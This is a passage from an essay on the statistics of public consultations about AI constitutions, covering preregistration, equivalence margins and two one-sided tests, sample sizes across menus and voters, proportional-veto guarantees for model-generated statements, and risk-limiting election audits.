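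Some steps cannot be done blind to the votes. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write constitutions for AI models, kept only the 20 crowdsourced items with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement. This selection depends on the votes, but it needs no judgement once the researchers have fixed the number at 20. Moderation is blind when organisers approve statements before participants see them, as many Polis organisers do, but a statement that waits for approval reaches fewer voters.

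Where blinding is possible, it stops curators from adjusting the list to fit the votes, but it does not make them neutral. They can still guess that nearly everyone will agree that an AI should not be racist, and those who work for the developer know what the company would prefer.

Other changes will come up during the process, and a time-stamped log can record them. Each entry would give the change, the reason, the number of votes already cast and, where possible, the result under the original plan. The log should also cover software, because Polis's routing bug caused some organisers to depart from the expected design without knowing it. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) provides a model by publishing a timeline of revisions to the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which has hosted 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants.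 Readers can use the timeline to work out the state of the software during each deliberation.

### Whether registration stops a process from learning

One serious objection is that organisers should adapt how they collect public input as they listen to participants. Participants may say that a question is badly framed or that the list ignores something important, and a fixed plan seems to require the organisers to carry on regardless. Many researchers have the same worry about their own work. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 54 per cent of those who had never preregistered a study were concerned about low flexibility.

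*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* calls it a misconception that preregistration traps researchers in their earlier decisions, since a deviation can improve a study if they report it. This is right in principle, but changing a plan can also damage a study's credibility. In the survey, 17 per cent of researchers with experience of preregistration said they had met this problem. A company that expects journalists to treat every logged change as an admission of failure will be tempted to log fewer changes, or to register a plan so vague that nothing would count as a deviation.

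Organisers can do much of their learning before registration. Huang and colleagues learned from pilots that they needed seed statements and screening questions. Organisers could keep this stage completely open and register only the round whose result will inform training. They can also register a process that adapts, if it does so by a published rule, as Polis's routing does. A constitution that the public revises repeatedly would need a new plan for each revision, which could use everything the organisers had learned from the last one.

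A flaw is hard to handle when participants discover it in the final round, after many of them have voted. If organisers correct a misleading seed statement and continue, people who voted before and after the correction will have voted on different statements. The safest course is to correct the statement, register again and recruit new participants. If the organisers can't afford that, they can report the result with the log and claim only that these participants preferred these statements on this list.

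## Choosing the margin within which two results count as the same

Two menus will rarely produce exactly the same percentages, even if the choice of menu makes no difference, because different people vote on each one. Organisers who register a stability check therefore have to say how large a difference they will ignore, which is called the equivalence margin. Researchers often avoid choosing a margin by running an ordinary significance test and treating two results as the same if the test finds no difference.

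### Why a non-significant difference is not sameness

Suppose organisers divide 1,000 people at random between two menus. A principle that appears on both gets 74 per cent approval under menu A (370 of 500 people) and 71 per cent under menu B (355 of 500). The standard error, which indicates how much the gap would vary by chance, is

SE = √(0.74 × 0.26 / 500 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 500) = 0.028, or 2.8 points

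In an ordinary test, the analyst assumes that the true difference is zero and checks whether the data would then be surprising. Here, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 points or more about 29 per cent of the time, so the difference is not significant. But with 500 people per menu, the same test would miss a true difference of 5 points more than half the time.

Smaller studies miss even larger differences. With 50 people per menu, a difference between 74 and 60 per cent would not be significant either, so a developer could make its results look stable by recruiting fewer people. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem with claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. The mistake is also common in research. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, almost all of which based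 that conclusion on a non-significant result.

### Two one-sided tests

In an equivalence test, the analyst assumes that the two results differ by at least the margin, m, and concludes that they are equivalent only if the data contradict this assumption. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), has four steps, in which d is the observed difference of 3 points.

1. Choose m before seeing the data, for example 5 points.
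2. Test whether the true difference could be −5 points or lower: z = (d + m) / SE = 8 / 2.82 = 2.83, which gives p = 0.002.
3. Test whether it could be +5 points or higher: z = (d − m) / SE = −2 / 2.82 = −0.71, which gives p = 0.24.
4. Declare equivalence only if both p-values are below 0.05.

The data rule out a difference of 5 points in favour of menu B but not one of 5 points in favour of menu A, so they do not show equivalence. The 90 per cent confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, leads to the same answer. It runs from −1.6 to 7.6 points, and equivalence would require the whole interval to lie between −5 and +5.

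The interval is 90 per cent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 per cent error on one side. Running two tests does not double the risk of a false claim, since the true difference cannot be both above +5 and below −5. The draft of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) sets a stricter standard, a 95 per cent interval, which here runs from −2.5 to 8.5. With a margin of 8 points, the two menus would count as equivalent under the 90 per cent interval but not the 95 per cent one, so organisers should register which interval they will use along with the margin.

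Lakens points out that the results of the two kinds of test can combine in four ways. These invented results show all four, with a margin of 5 points.

| People per menu | Approval under A and B | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74% and 71% | −1.6 to 7.6 | No | No |
| 500 | 74% and 64% | 5.2 to 14.8 | Yes | No |
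| 5,000 | 74% and 74% | −1.4 to 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 74% and 71% | 1.5 to 4.5 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row the menus produce different results, but the organisers decided beforehand that a gap of this size would not matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles for testing language models in English and Korean, contains a real example. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but no gap exceeded 4.8 points, which was within the 10-point margin.

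Whether two results count as the same depends heavily on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of language models by their average prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with 0.03.

### How other fields justify their margins

The best-known margin applies to generic drugs. A manufacturer typically gives volunteers its copy and the original on separate occasions, then measures how much of each drug reaches the blood and how high the concentration peaks. For each measure, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages usually has to fall between 80 and 125 per cent. These limits are symmetrical as ratios, because 80 is to 100 as 100 is to 125. The FDA's draft *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) bases the range on a clinical judgement that products outside it should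 not reach the market. The list of changes published with the final version (2026) does not mention the range.

The FDA starts from the decision that the result will inform. Organisers of public input could do the same by asking how far approval would have to fall before they left a principle out.

When an effective drug already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical. Companies can instead run a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new drug is not worse than the existing one by more than a margin. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes two margins. M1 is the existing drug's whole advantage over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. A new drug that is worse than the existing one by M1 may be no better than a placebo, so M1 is the widest possible margin. M2 is how much of that advantage clinicians are willing to lose.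 In an example from the European Medicines Agency's draft, the existing drug's estimated advantage is between 10 and 16 units. The cautious value for M1 is then 10, and a margin of 4 preserves at least 60 per cent of the advantage.

EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, objected to the FDA's 2010 draft because M2 is a judgement, whereas M1 comes from data. It proposed that meeting M1 should be enough. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the FDA did not redefine M2 in the final version. EFSPI was right that M2 is subjective, but without it regulators would have to accept a drug that had lost nearly all of the existing drug's benefit.

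These precedents assume that one of the two treatments has already been shown to work. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* argues that showing equivalence between two new therapies would do little to advance knowledge if neither has much evidence behind it. Two menus usually have little evidence behind them too. If they give equivalent results, the organisers learn that the choice between them hardly mattered, but both menus may have left out the same popular option.

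Psychology has no regulator to set margins, so researchers choose a smallest effect size of interest, the smallest difference they would care about. Lakens prefers to derive it from theory or from costs and benefits. Where neither helps, he suggests using the smallest difference that the researchers can reliably test with the participants they can afford. The European Medicines Agency rejects this for drugs in its draft, writing that it is "not good practice to define an arbitrary achievable margin".

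In the worked example, with 500 people per menu, the smallest margin that gives an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence, if the menus really are equivalent, is about 8.3 points. The 90 per cent interval ends at 7.6, so with that margin the two results would count as the same, but only because the organisers could not afford more people. Lakens acknowledges that a margin chosen this way does not show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone. That may be acceptable in a psychology paper, but not when a developer is claiming public support. Organisers with a small budget can still report that they have ruled out differences larger than 7.6 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such a figure an exclusion bound and distinguishes it from a declaration of equivalence.

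A better basis for the margin is the smallest difference people notice. On a 100-millimetre scale of back pain, *Making 'null effects' informative* reports a smallest meaningful difference of 9 millimetres, because that is where patients start to say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". Researchers cannot always find such a threshold. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a survey in 43 countries, instead used a conventional small effect, a tenth of a standard deviation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points because its better and worse groups of models differed by 30 to 48 points, and also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

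Organisers of public input could copy the pain researchers by showing people pairs of rules, or pairs of responses from models trained on those rules, and asking whether the difference matters to them. The margin would be the smallest difference that most people say matters.

### Small losses that add up

A margin that is harmless once can do damage when organisers use it repeatedly. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how effectiveness declines over time when a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator in the next round of trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives the example of four successive treatments that are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent less effective than the original standard, although each is compared only with the one before it. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation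 of Treatment* reports the finding in its title from an observational study of registered and published trials.

A developer that revises its rules every year could have the same problem. Suppose approval of a principle falls from 74 per cent to 70, 66, 62 and 58 as the organisers change the menu. With enough voters, every comparison with the previous year would pass a 5-point test, although approval has fallen by 16 points overall. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* warns of a similar problem in AI systems that work on their own output, where differences too small to fail a test can accumulate over generations.

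For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends tying margins partly to the original placebo-controlled trials. Organisers would do better to give the original menu to some of each year's participants than to compare every new result with the original 74 per cent. People may have changed their minds since then, and comparing with the old figure would make a real change of opinion look like a fault in the menu. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* similarly tests all lengths of treatment in one trial instead of in a sequence.

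### Three places to put the margin

Organisers can compare how many people approve each principle, which principles reach the final list, or how models trained on the two lists behave.

| What the margin applies to | Example of a margin | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each principle | 5 points | A second group of voters |
| Share of principles that survive | At least 90% | A second complete process, with its own moderation and merging, and people to match the two lists |
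| Behaviour of trained models | 5 points on each topic | Everything above, several training runs per list, and raters for the responses |

Approval is the easiest to test, but a difference in approval does not always change the rules. Under the 2023 cutoff of Huang and colleagues, which works out at about 85 per cent agreement in each opinion group, a statement that falls from 97 to 89 per cent in both groups fails a 5-point test but stays in the constitution. One that falls from 86 to 84 per cent passes but drops out. Requiring every principle to pass also makes long lists likely to fail. If each of 75 principles independently had a 95 per cent chance of passing, all of them would pass only about 2 per cent of the time.

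The share of principles that survive is closer to what the developer uses. Organisers would count how many principles from the first list also appear on the second, either exactly or as close equivalents, with equivalence judged by people who don't know which list is which. They could resample their participants by computer to see how uncertain that share is. They should also repeat the first menu with new people, because some principles will move on or off the list by chance. A statement whose true score is exactly at the cutoff has about an even chance of passing each time, so two runs of the same menu will give different results for it about half the time.

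The 2023 experiment suggests an outer limit for this share, similar to M1. The public's constitution and Anthropic's own shared about half of their concepts. If two public constitutions from different menus also shared only about half, changing the menu would have affected the rules about as much as asking the public did. Any reasonable margin must be much tighter. But the share gives every principle the same weight, so if 68 of 75 survive, the result is 91 per cent whether the missing seven concern politeness or suicide.

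Users experience the behaviour of the trained models, but comparing that behaviour costs the most. Each list needs more than one training run, because results vary between runs of the same list. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, two runs of one configuration with different random seeds differed by 0.013, about two-thirds of the strict margin of 0.02. Developers could save money by first giving a single model each list as written instructions and training only if the responses differ, though instructions and training may not have the same effect.

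### When principles and behaviour disagree

Suppose menu A leads to the principle "The AI should not help people harass others" and menu B to "The AI should treat everyone with respect". Two people comparing the resulting lists of principles could reasonably disagree about whether these are equivalent. But if the model had already learned to refuse to write abusive messages, it would refuse after training on either principle, so the choice of menu would make no difference to anyone who asked for one.

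Two nearly identical lists of principles can also produce models that behave differently. Suppose two lists of 75 principles are identical except that only one contains "Choose the response that is least scary", which comes from the 2023 public constitution. By the survival measure, they are almost 99 per cent the same. The developer trains a model on each list and gives both models 1,000 requests, 40 of them for horror stories. One model refuses 30 of the 40 and the other refuses 2, and they treat the remaining requests alike. The overall refusal rates differ by only 2.8 points, which could pass a 5-point test, but the rates for horror stories differ by 70 points. A margin for behaviour therefore has to apply to each topic separately, and organisers have to register the topics in advance.

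*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, describes the 2023 public model's performance as equivalent or even superior to that of the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. But the two scored alike on tests of knowledge and mathematics, which would probably not detect a difference in values. They differed on social bias, and Huang and colleagues note that the public model's lower bias about disability fits its constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

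A test that cannot detect differences makes any two results look equivalent. Drug regulators call the ability to detect them assay sensitivity, and the European Medicines Agency considers it critical for equivalence trials. If half of the participants click at random, a true gap of 8 points in approval shrinks to 4 and may fall within a 5-point margin. If training on a constitution barely affects a model, any two constitutions will produce similar models, and a developer could pass the test because its training was weak. Organisers can check for this by adding a case that ought to fail, such as a deliberately slanted menu or a model trained on contrary principles. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* includes such a control, a model with a different internal component, and the measurements distinguished it from the others.

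The right measure depends on what the developer wants to claim. To claim that the public chose a principle, it has to show that the public still chooses that principle from a different menu, even if the models trained on the two lists behave similarly. To claim that the choice of menu did not affect users, it has to compare how those models behave.

### Fixed margins and margins that tighten with the stakes

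A fixed margin, such as 5 points for every principle, is easy to announce and hard to adjust after the fact, but it applies the same margin to a rule about tone as to a rule about suicidal users. Drug regulators are stricter with some drugs than others. For narrow therapeutic index drugs, where a small change in dose can cause serious harm, the FDA's 2022 draft guidance requires a generic to fall within the usual range and also to pass a test whose limits shrink when the original drug's blood levels vary little from one dose to the next.

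Organisers could similarly allow 10 points for tone, 5 for privacy and 2 for advice about self-harm. Halving a margin roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so the smaller margins would require much larger samples. The margin can also differ by direction. Organisers might accept a second menu that raised approval of a safeguard by 5 points but not one that lowered it by more than 2.

Margins that tighten as the stakes rise are the better choice if organisers publish the categories before anyone votes and the developer does not assign them alone. The main objection is that somebody has to decide which topics are high-stakes, and a developer could put the topics it finds inconvenient in the loosest category. But a fixed margin also involves a judgement, because it treats all topics as having the same stakes.

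There will also be pressure to loosen margins. A developer might argue that a menu written by a language model deserves a wider margin because it is cheaper and available in more languages. Medical researchers have made similar arguments. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found that studies of stents and heart valves often allowed relative margins above 1.5, so a new device could pass even if it might cause 50% more bad outcomes than the old one. In some of these trials, the new device had no clear advantage to offset that risk. The European Medicines Agency does not accept an assumed advantage as a reason for a wider margin. Organisers could follow the same rule, keeping the margin unchanged and reporting lower cost or wider reach separately.

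The FDA warns that too wide a margin can lead to a false conclusion that a drug works. The company then gains a product, and patients bear the harm. Public input creates similar incentives. A wide margin saves the developer money and makes its claims easier to support, while the harm falls on users who live with a rule that voters would have rejected if given a different menu of options. Most of these users did not vote and cannot tell that the rule was unstable.

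A tight margin can also hurt the public. If a popular principle fails a test with a 2-point margin only because too few people voted, the developer will probably keep its own rule, which may have no public support. Organisers should therefore consider what would replace a failed principle when they set the margin. For example, a tight margin makes little sense for a proposed safeguard against manipulation if the alternative is no safeguard.

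## How many participants and how many menus a stability claim needs

Even a popular principle can fail a stability check if too few people vote on it, and organisers can mistake an unstable principle for a stable one if they try too few menus. More voters do not make up for too few menus. The calculations below assume that participants are a random sample and vote independently. Real samples usually do not meet these assumptions, so the numbers are closer to minimums than to targets.

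### Votes per statement in the 2023 experiment

In the Anthropic experiment, 1,002 people cast 38,252 votes and moderation left 275 statements, an average of 139 votes per statement. Suppose that the two opinion groups were the same size, so that about 70 members of each voted on a given statement, and that 85 per cent agreed in both. The group-aware consensus score is then 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, almost exactly the cutoff of 0.723. Its standard error is approximately

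SE = GAC × √[(1 − p₁) / (p₁n₁) + (1 − p₂) / (p₂n₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that agree in each group and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of voters. Here this comes to 0.7225 × √(2 × 0.15 / (0.85 × 70)) = 0.051, so the 95 per cent range is the score plus or minus 0.10, or 0.62 to 0.82. The next table shows how often a statement would pass the cutoff if the organisers repeated the vote with new people.

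| True agreement in each group | True score | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | 0.65 | 9% |
| 83.7% | 0.70 | 33% |
| 85.0% | 0.7225 | 50% |
| 86.6% | 0.75 | 71% |
| 89.4% | 0.80 | 95% |

The median statement in the experiment scored 0.70. If that was its true score, it would pass about a third of the time.

The figure of 139 votes is uncertain. Huang and colleagues report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is 38 each. The gap may exist because they removed invalid participants and comments after the conversation. If the people who remained cast 34 votes each, the average statement received 124 votes, and the range widens slightly to 0.11 either way. The votes were probably not spread evenly, because Polis shows popular statements more often and late statements have less time to collect votes. A statement with half the average votes has a range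 of 0.14 either way. These ranges also assume the two opinion groups are fixed, although Polis derived them from the same votes.

To narrow the range to 0.03 either way, organisers would need about 1,570 votes per statement. They could recruit about 11,300 people who each vote as often as the 2023 participants did, or cut the list to 38 statements and have about 1,570 people vote on all of them. The shorter list would give precise scores for the remaining statements but make the result depend much more on which ones the organisers removed.

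### People needed to show that two menus agree

An equivalence test needs more people than most consultations recruit. If each menu has its own participants, the number needed per menu is

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)² / m²

where p is approval and m is the margin. For the usual 5 per cent error rate on each side, z₁ is 1.645. For an 80 per cent chance of passing when the menus really are equivalent, z₂ is 1.282, because the 20 per cent risk of failing is split between the two sides. With 72 per cent approval and a 5-point margin, n = 2 × 0.72 × 0.28 × 8.564 / 0.0025, or about 1,380.

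| Margin | People per menu | People for two menus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 350 | 700 |
| 5 points | 1,380 | 2,760 |
| 3 points | 3,840 | 7,680 |
| 2 points | 8,630 | 17,260 |

These figures hold only if approval is exactly the same on both menus. If it truly differs by 2 points, a difference that a 5-point margin is meant to allow, the organisers need about 2,770 people per menu. The 95 per cent interval that the European Medicines Agency's draft requires would raise the figure of 1,380 to about 1,700.

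The number of participants needed also depends on how divided people are. For a 5-point margin, a principle with 90 per cent approval needs about 620 people per menu, and one with 50 per cent needs about 1,710. Contested topics, where public input is most useful, therefore need the most participants.

These figures count only people who vote on the principle. If each person votes on one statement in seven, as in 2023, the organisers need nearly 10,000 people per menu to collect 1,380 votes on each statement. For an 80 per cent chance that all 75 principles on a list pass, they need about 3,440 votes per principle on each menu, assuming every principle has 72 per cent approval and the tests are independent.

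### Why more voters do not remove differences between menus

Suppose organisers want to know how many people would approve of a principle on average across all defensible menus. They choose M menus at random and divide N people equally among them. The error of their estimate is then approximately

SE = √[σ² / M + p(1 − p) / N]

where σ is the standard deviation of approval across menus. Nobody has measured σ for rules about AI behaviour. If it is 4 points and average approval is 72 per cent, the errors are as follows.

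| Design | Error from the menus | Error from the people | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people on one menu | 4.0 points | 1.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 10,000 people on one menu | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 500 people on each of 2 menus | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 people on each of 10 menus | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 people on each of 50 menus | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Spreading the first thousand people over ten menus cuts the error by more than half, while adding nine thousand people to a single menu barely reduces it. The reduction from using ten menus depends on the assumed σ. If approval varied by only 1 point across menus, ten menus would reduce the error from 1.7 to 1.5 points, which might not be worth the work of writing them.

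Ten groups of 100 people, each given a different menu, measure average support quite precisely but give a poor estimate of how much support varies between menus. Chance alone gives the ten results a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the true standard deviation between menus, σ, is 4 points, the results will have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the usual test will detect a difference between the menus only about 40 per cent of the time. When the observed standard deviation is exactly 6 points, the 90 per cent interval for σ runs from 0 to about 9 points.

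A developer might instead want to claim that a rule survives on nearly all defensible menus. If a fraction f of menus would fail to produce the rule, the chance that M randomly chosen menus all produce it is (1 − f)^M. For f = 0.1, this falls below 5 per cent at M = 29. So if all 29 of 29 menus produce the rule, organisers can be 95 per cent confident that more than 90 per cent of such menus would. If they test only five menus and all five produce it, the same confidence level supports a claim about only more than about 55 per cent of menus. Both figures assume that the organisers drew the menus at random from a collection defined beforehand, and that each menu had enough voters to make its result clear.

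### Predicting a winner from a fixed list

Organisers often want to know only which option wins. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, worked out how many randomly chosen votes it takes to predict an election's winner with a given confidence. The number needed depends on the margin of victory, which is the fewest votes that would have to change to produce a different winner. They prove upper and lower limits on this number for many voting rules, without assuming anything about how opinions are distributed.

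For plurality, where the option with the most first choices wins, the number of participants needed depends on how close the contest is. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) reports that it doesn't depend on the size of the electorate or the number of candidates. If 60 per cent of people prefer one of two rules, a random sample of about 65 will pick the right winner 95 per cent of the time. If only 52 per cent prefer it, the sample has to be about 1,690. A developer with 1,000 participants can therefore identify a clear winner as reliably for a whole country as for a town, but it can't know before the vote whether the winner will be clear.

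This is harder when the result depends on winning in several places or groups, for example if organisers adopt a rule only when it wins in most countries. *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (2022) studies elections decided district by district and describes its results as preliminary. In a consultation, nobody usually knows the margin in advance, and the paper's method for that case works only for two candidates.

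All of these results assume a fixed list of candidates. Organisers can use them to judge how well a sample predicts what everyone would choose from that list, but not what people would choose from a different one.

### When a model can write any number of statements

A language model can write an almost endless supply of statements, so no list of candidates is ever complete. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) calculate how many statements and voters it takes to find a statement that counts as common ground. They define common ground using the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The core consists of the statements that no group of voters can veto, and each group's veto power is proportional to its size. A group with 30 per cent of the voters can veto a statement if its members all prefer the same set of statements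 to it and that set makes up more than 70 per cent of the total. For a group with 60 per cent of the voters, the set only has to make up more than 40 per cent.

Chooi and colleagues add a tolerance, ε, which makes vetoes harder. A group T among n voters can veto a statement if

share of statements that all of T prefer to it > 1 − |T| / n + ε

The share depends on how often the generator produces each statement. Since no share can exceed 1, a group smaller than ε cannot veto any statement.

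Chooi and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. With no tolerance, the minority can veto the insult if it makes up more than 1 per cent of voters. With a tolerance of 0.1, the minority must exceed 11 per cent. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, ignores how many copies of an option there are, so if voters see all the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins.

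#### Why finding a good statement is easier than recognising one

The core with tolerance ε always contains at least a share ε of what the generator produces. To prove this, Chooi and colleagues imagine the voters taking turns to strike out the statements they like least, each removing an equal part of a total of 1 − ε. A share ε is left at the end, and no group can veto any of it. The chance that m random statements all miss the core is therefore at most (1 − ε)^m, and it takes

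m = ln(1/δ) / ε

statements to reduce that chance to δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is 30.

Organisers who have generated 30 statements probably have a good one but don't know which it is. Chooi and colleagues prove that the following procedure finds a good one with probability 1 − δ.

1. Ask the generator for τ statements.
2. Pick a voter at random, who removes the statement they like least.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement is left.

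The number of statements they require is

τ = (8 / ε²) × ln[(32 / ε²δ) × ln(32 / ε²δ)]

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 32 / (ε²δ) is 64,000, its natural logarithm is 11.07, and τ = 800 × 13.47, or about 10,780. The procedure uses one fewer voter than statements, regardless of population size.

| Tolerance (95% confidence) | Statements needed to include a good one | Statements and voters needed to identify one |
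|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 980 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 2,390 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 10,780 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 1.5 million |

A consultation with 1,000 participants could therefore guarantee only a tolerance of about 0.3, at which no group smaller than 30 per cent of voters has a veto. The work would also be impossible for people. At a tolerance of 0.1, the first voter would have to find the worst of 10,780 statements. Comparing the statements in pairs would take about 58 million comparisons, or 5,400 per voter.

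The figure of 10,780 is enough for any population and any generator, though most cases may need far fewer. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no procedure can always succeed with fewer statements or voters than some constant times ln(1/δ) / ε². In the hardest cases, halving the tolerance ε therefore at least roughly quadruples the number required.

The same formulas apply to the Habermas Machine. In Chooi and colleagues' account, it holds four simulated votes on 16 statements each, and the group ranks the four winners. Tessler and colleagues' example uses 32 statements per vote. Sixteen random statements have at least an 81 per cent chance of including one from the core at a tolerance of 0.1, since 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81. Four random statements would have at least a 34 per cent chance, but the four finalists are not random, because each has already won a simulated vote. All 64 statements have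 a 99.9 per cent chance of including one from the core, but it may lose its simulated vote before anyone reads it, because the Schulze method does not select for statements in the core.

#### A guarantee relative to one generator

Because the generator's output determines how much each veto counts, the guarantee holds only for that generator. Suppose half of the voters prefer statement A to statement B and the other half prefer B. If the generator writes A 60 per cent of the time, the voters who prefer A can veto B, since 60 per cent is more than the 50 per cent they need, but the voters who prefer B cannot veto A. If the generator instead wrote B 60 per cent of the time, B would be the common ground, although no voter's preferences had changed. Chooi and colleagues use almost the same example to prove their lower limit on the number of statements.

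They accept that organisers must choose a generator that voters find broadly acceptable. They suggest a base model (one without the later training that shapes a chatbot's opinions), a model trained to be neutral, or a model that answers in the role of a randomly chosen voter. The last option seems easiest to defend in public, because it ties the weight of each statement to the population. But the model may imitate some voters badly, and the developer still chooses the model.

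Menus from a single generator may therefore share a lean that no number of menus would reveal. With G generators, the earlier formula gains a third term:

SE = √[σ_g² / G + σ² / M + p(1 − p) / N]

Here σ_g is the standard deviation of average approval across generators. If we assume it is 3 points, 100 people on each of ten menus from one generator give an error of 3.6 points instead of 1.9. If five generators write two menus each, the error is 2.3 points.

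#### What the experiments found

Chooi and colleagues tested their approach on synthetic voters. For each of six policy topics, they selected 100 invented people with detailed profiles. A language model, GPT-5 mini, wrote one statement for each person and then ranked all 100 statements on each person's behalf. The researchers gave several voting rules access to only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They then measured each winner's critical ε, the smallest tolerance at which it belongs to the core for all 100 voters and statements. They repeated this 40 times per topic. Lower values are better, and these are the averages for three of the topics:

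| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule that selects from the core | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0128 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0072 |

The veto rule did very well with twenty voters and twenty statements, which suggests that the proven requirement of 10,780 is far higher than ordinary cases need. But the sample was a fifth of the population, and one model had written and ranked everything, so these voters may have been easier to satisfy than real ones. A random statement had an average critical ε below 0.1 on all six topics, so a guarantee at a tolerance of 0.1 would exclude few bad choices for this kind of data. Plurality did worse than random choice on all six topics, perhaps because a statement can get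 the most first choices and still be ranked last by many voters.

The researchers also asked a model to write common-ground statements. For the general population, these were usually better than the plurality winners, but their quality dropped sharply when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, a model that knew only the topic produced statements with an average critical ε of 0.28, worse than a random statement (0.18), while the veto rule stayed at 0.001. Giving the model descriptions of the voters reduced its average to 0.11. Chooi and colleagues had expected a decline because developers train models to suit the general population. A developer that has its own model draft these statements should expect the same problem with any group whose views differ from what the model has learned.

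### What a budget of 1,000 people can show

If 1,000 people all vote on the same statement on one menu, organisers can estimate its approval there to within about 3 points either way. If organisers instead put 500 people on each of two menus, they have only a 9 per cent chance of showing that the menus are equivalent within 5 points, even if the menus are exactly equivalent.

Organisers can greatly reduce the number of participants they need by showing both menus to everyone, as in trials of generic drugs. If the correlation between people's two votes on a principle is 0.6, which is again an assumption, the 5-point test needs about 550 people instead of 2,760. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the menus look more alike than they are. Organisers could leave a few weeks between the two votes and randomise the order of the menus, then check for the problem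 by comparing only the first votes.

The number of answers from each person also matters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that one comparison per voter is enough to find the option with the highest average benefit, but not to learn how unequally the benefit is spread, while two are enough for both. Their proof assumes that people's preferences are a linear function of the numerical representation that a language model gives each text, but a simple example shows why one comparison is too few. If half of the voters agree with one principle and half with another, and each person answered only one of the questions, nobody can tell whether the same people agreed with both. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically collect such data without recording who gave which answer. Organisers of a public-input process should keep each person's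 answers together under an anonymous identifier.

Organisers with a small budget could use a model to predict the votes that people did not cast, but these predictions have errors, and making more predictions does not reduce a systematic error. Boehmer and colleagues' guarantee of proportional representation weakens as such errors grow, and they prove that no process could avoid most of this loss.

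For a claim about stability, ten menus with 100 people each are probably the best use of 1,000 participants. If average approval of a principle is 72 per cent and the observed results have a standard deviation of 6 points across menus, the true standard deviation could be as large as 9 points. Even then, a menu on which most people rejected the principle would be about two and a half standard deviations below the average, which would happen on fewer than one menu in a hundred if approval follows a bell curve. A study of 1,000 people can therefore show that a majority would support a popular principle on almost any menu of the kind tested, but not that a principle with 85 per cent support in each opinion group belongs above the 2023 cutoff, because a difference of a point or two between menus could reverse that result.

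This design works only for principles that appear on all ten menus. If each person casts about 38 votes, as in 2023, organisers could put ten principles on every menu and fill the other 28 places with statements that change from menu to menu. Testing all 75 principles of the 2023 public constitution this way would take about 7,500 people.

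## What election audits can and cannot certify

Election officials also have to decide how much checking is enough before a result takes effect. Several US states use risk-limiting audits, which check paper ballots and have a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting a wrong reported winner. These audits are an attractive model for a robustness threshold because officials set that minimum as a number in advance. But they rely on ballots that people can recount, and only some parts of a public-input process leave a comparable record.

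### How a risk-limiting audit works

Since 1965, California counties have counted the ballots from a random 1 per cent of precincts by hand. *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits* (Stark, 2008) shows that no fixed percentage short of 100 works for every contest, because the strength of the evidence from a sample depends on the margin of victory, the number and size of the precincts, and the errors found. Other statisticians had calculated how many precincts to check for a good chance of finding at least one error if the reported winner was wrong. But hand counts routinely turn up small errors, and these methods did not include a rule for what to do next. Stark calls a procedure incomplete unless it always ends in either confirmation of the outcome or a full recount.

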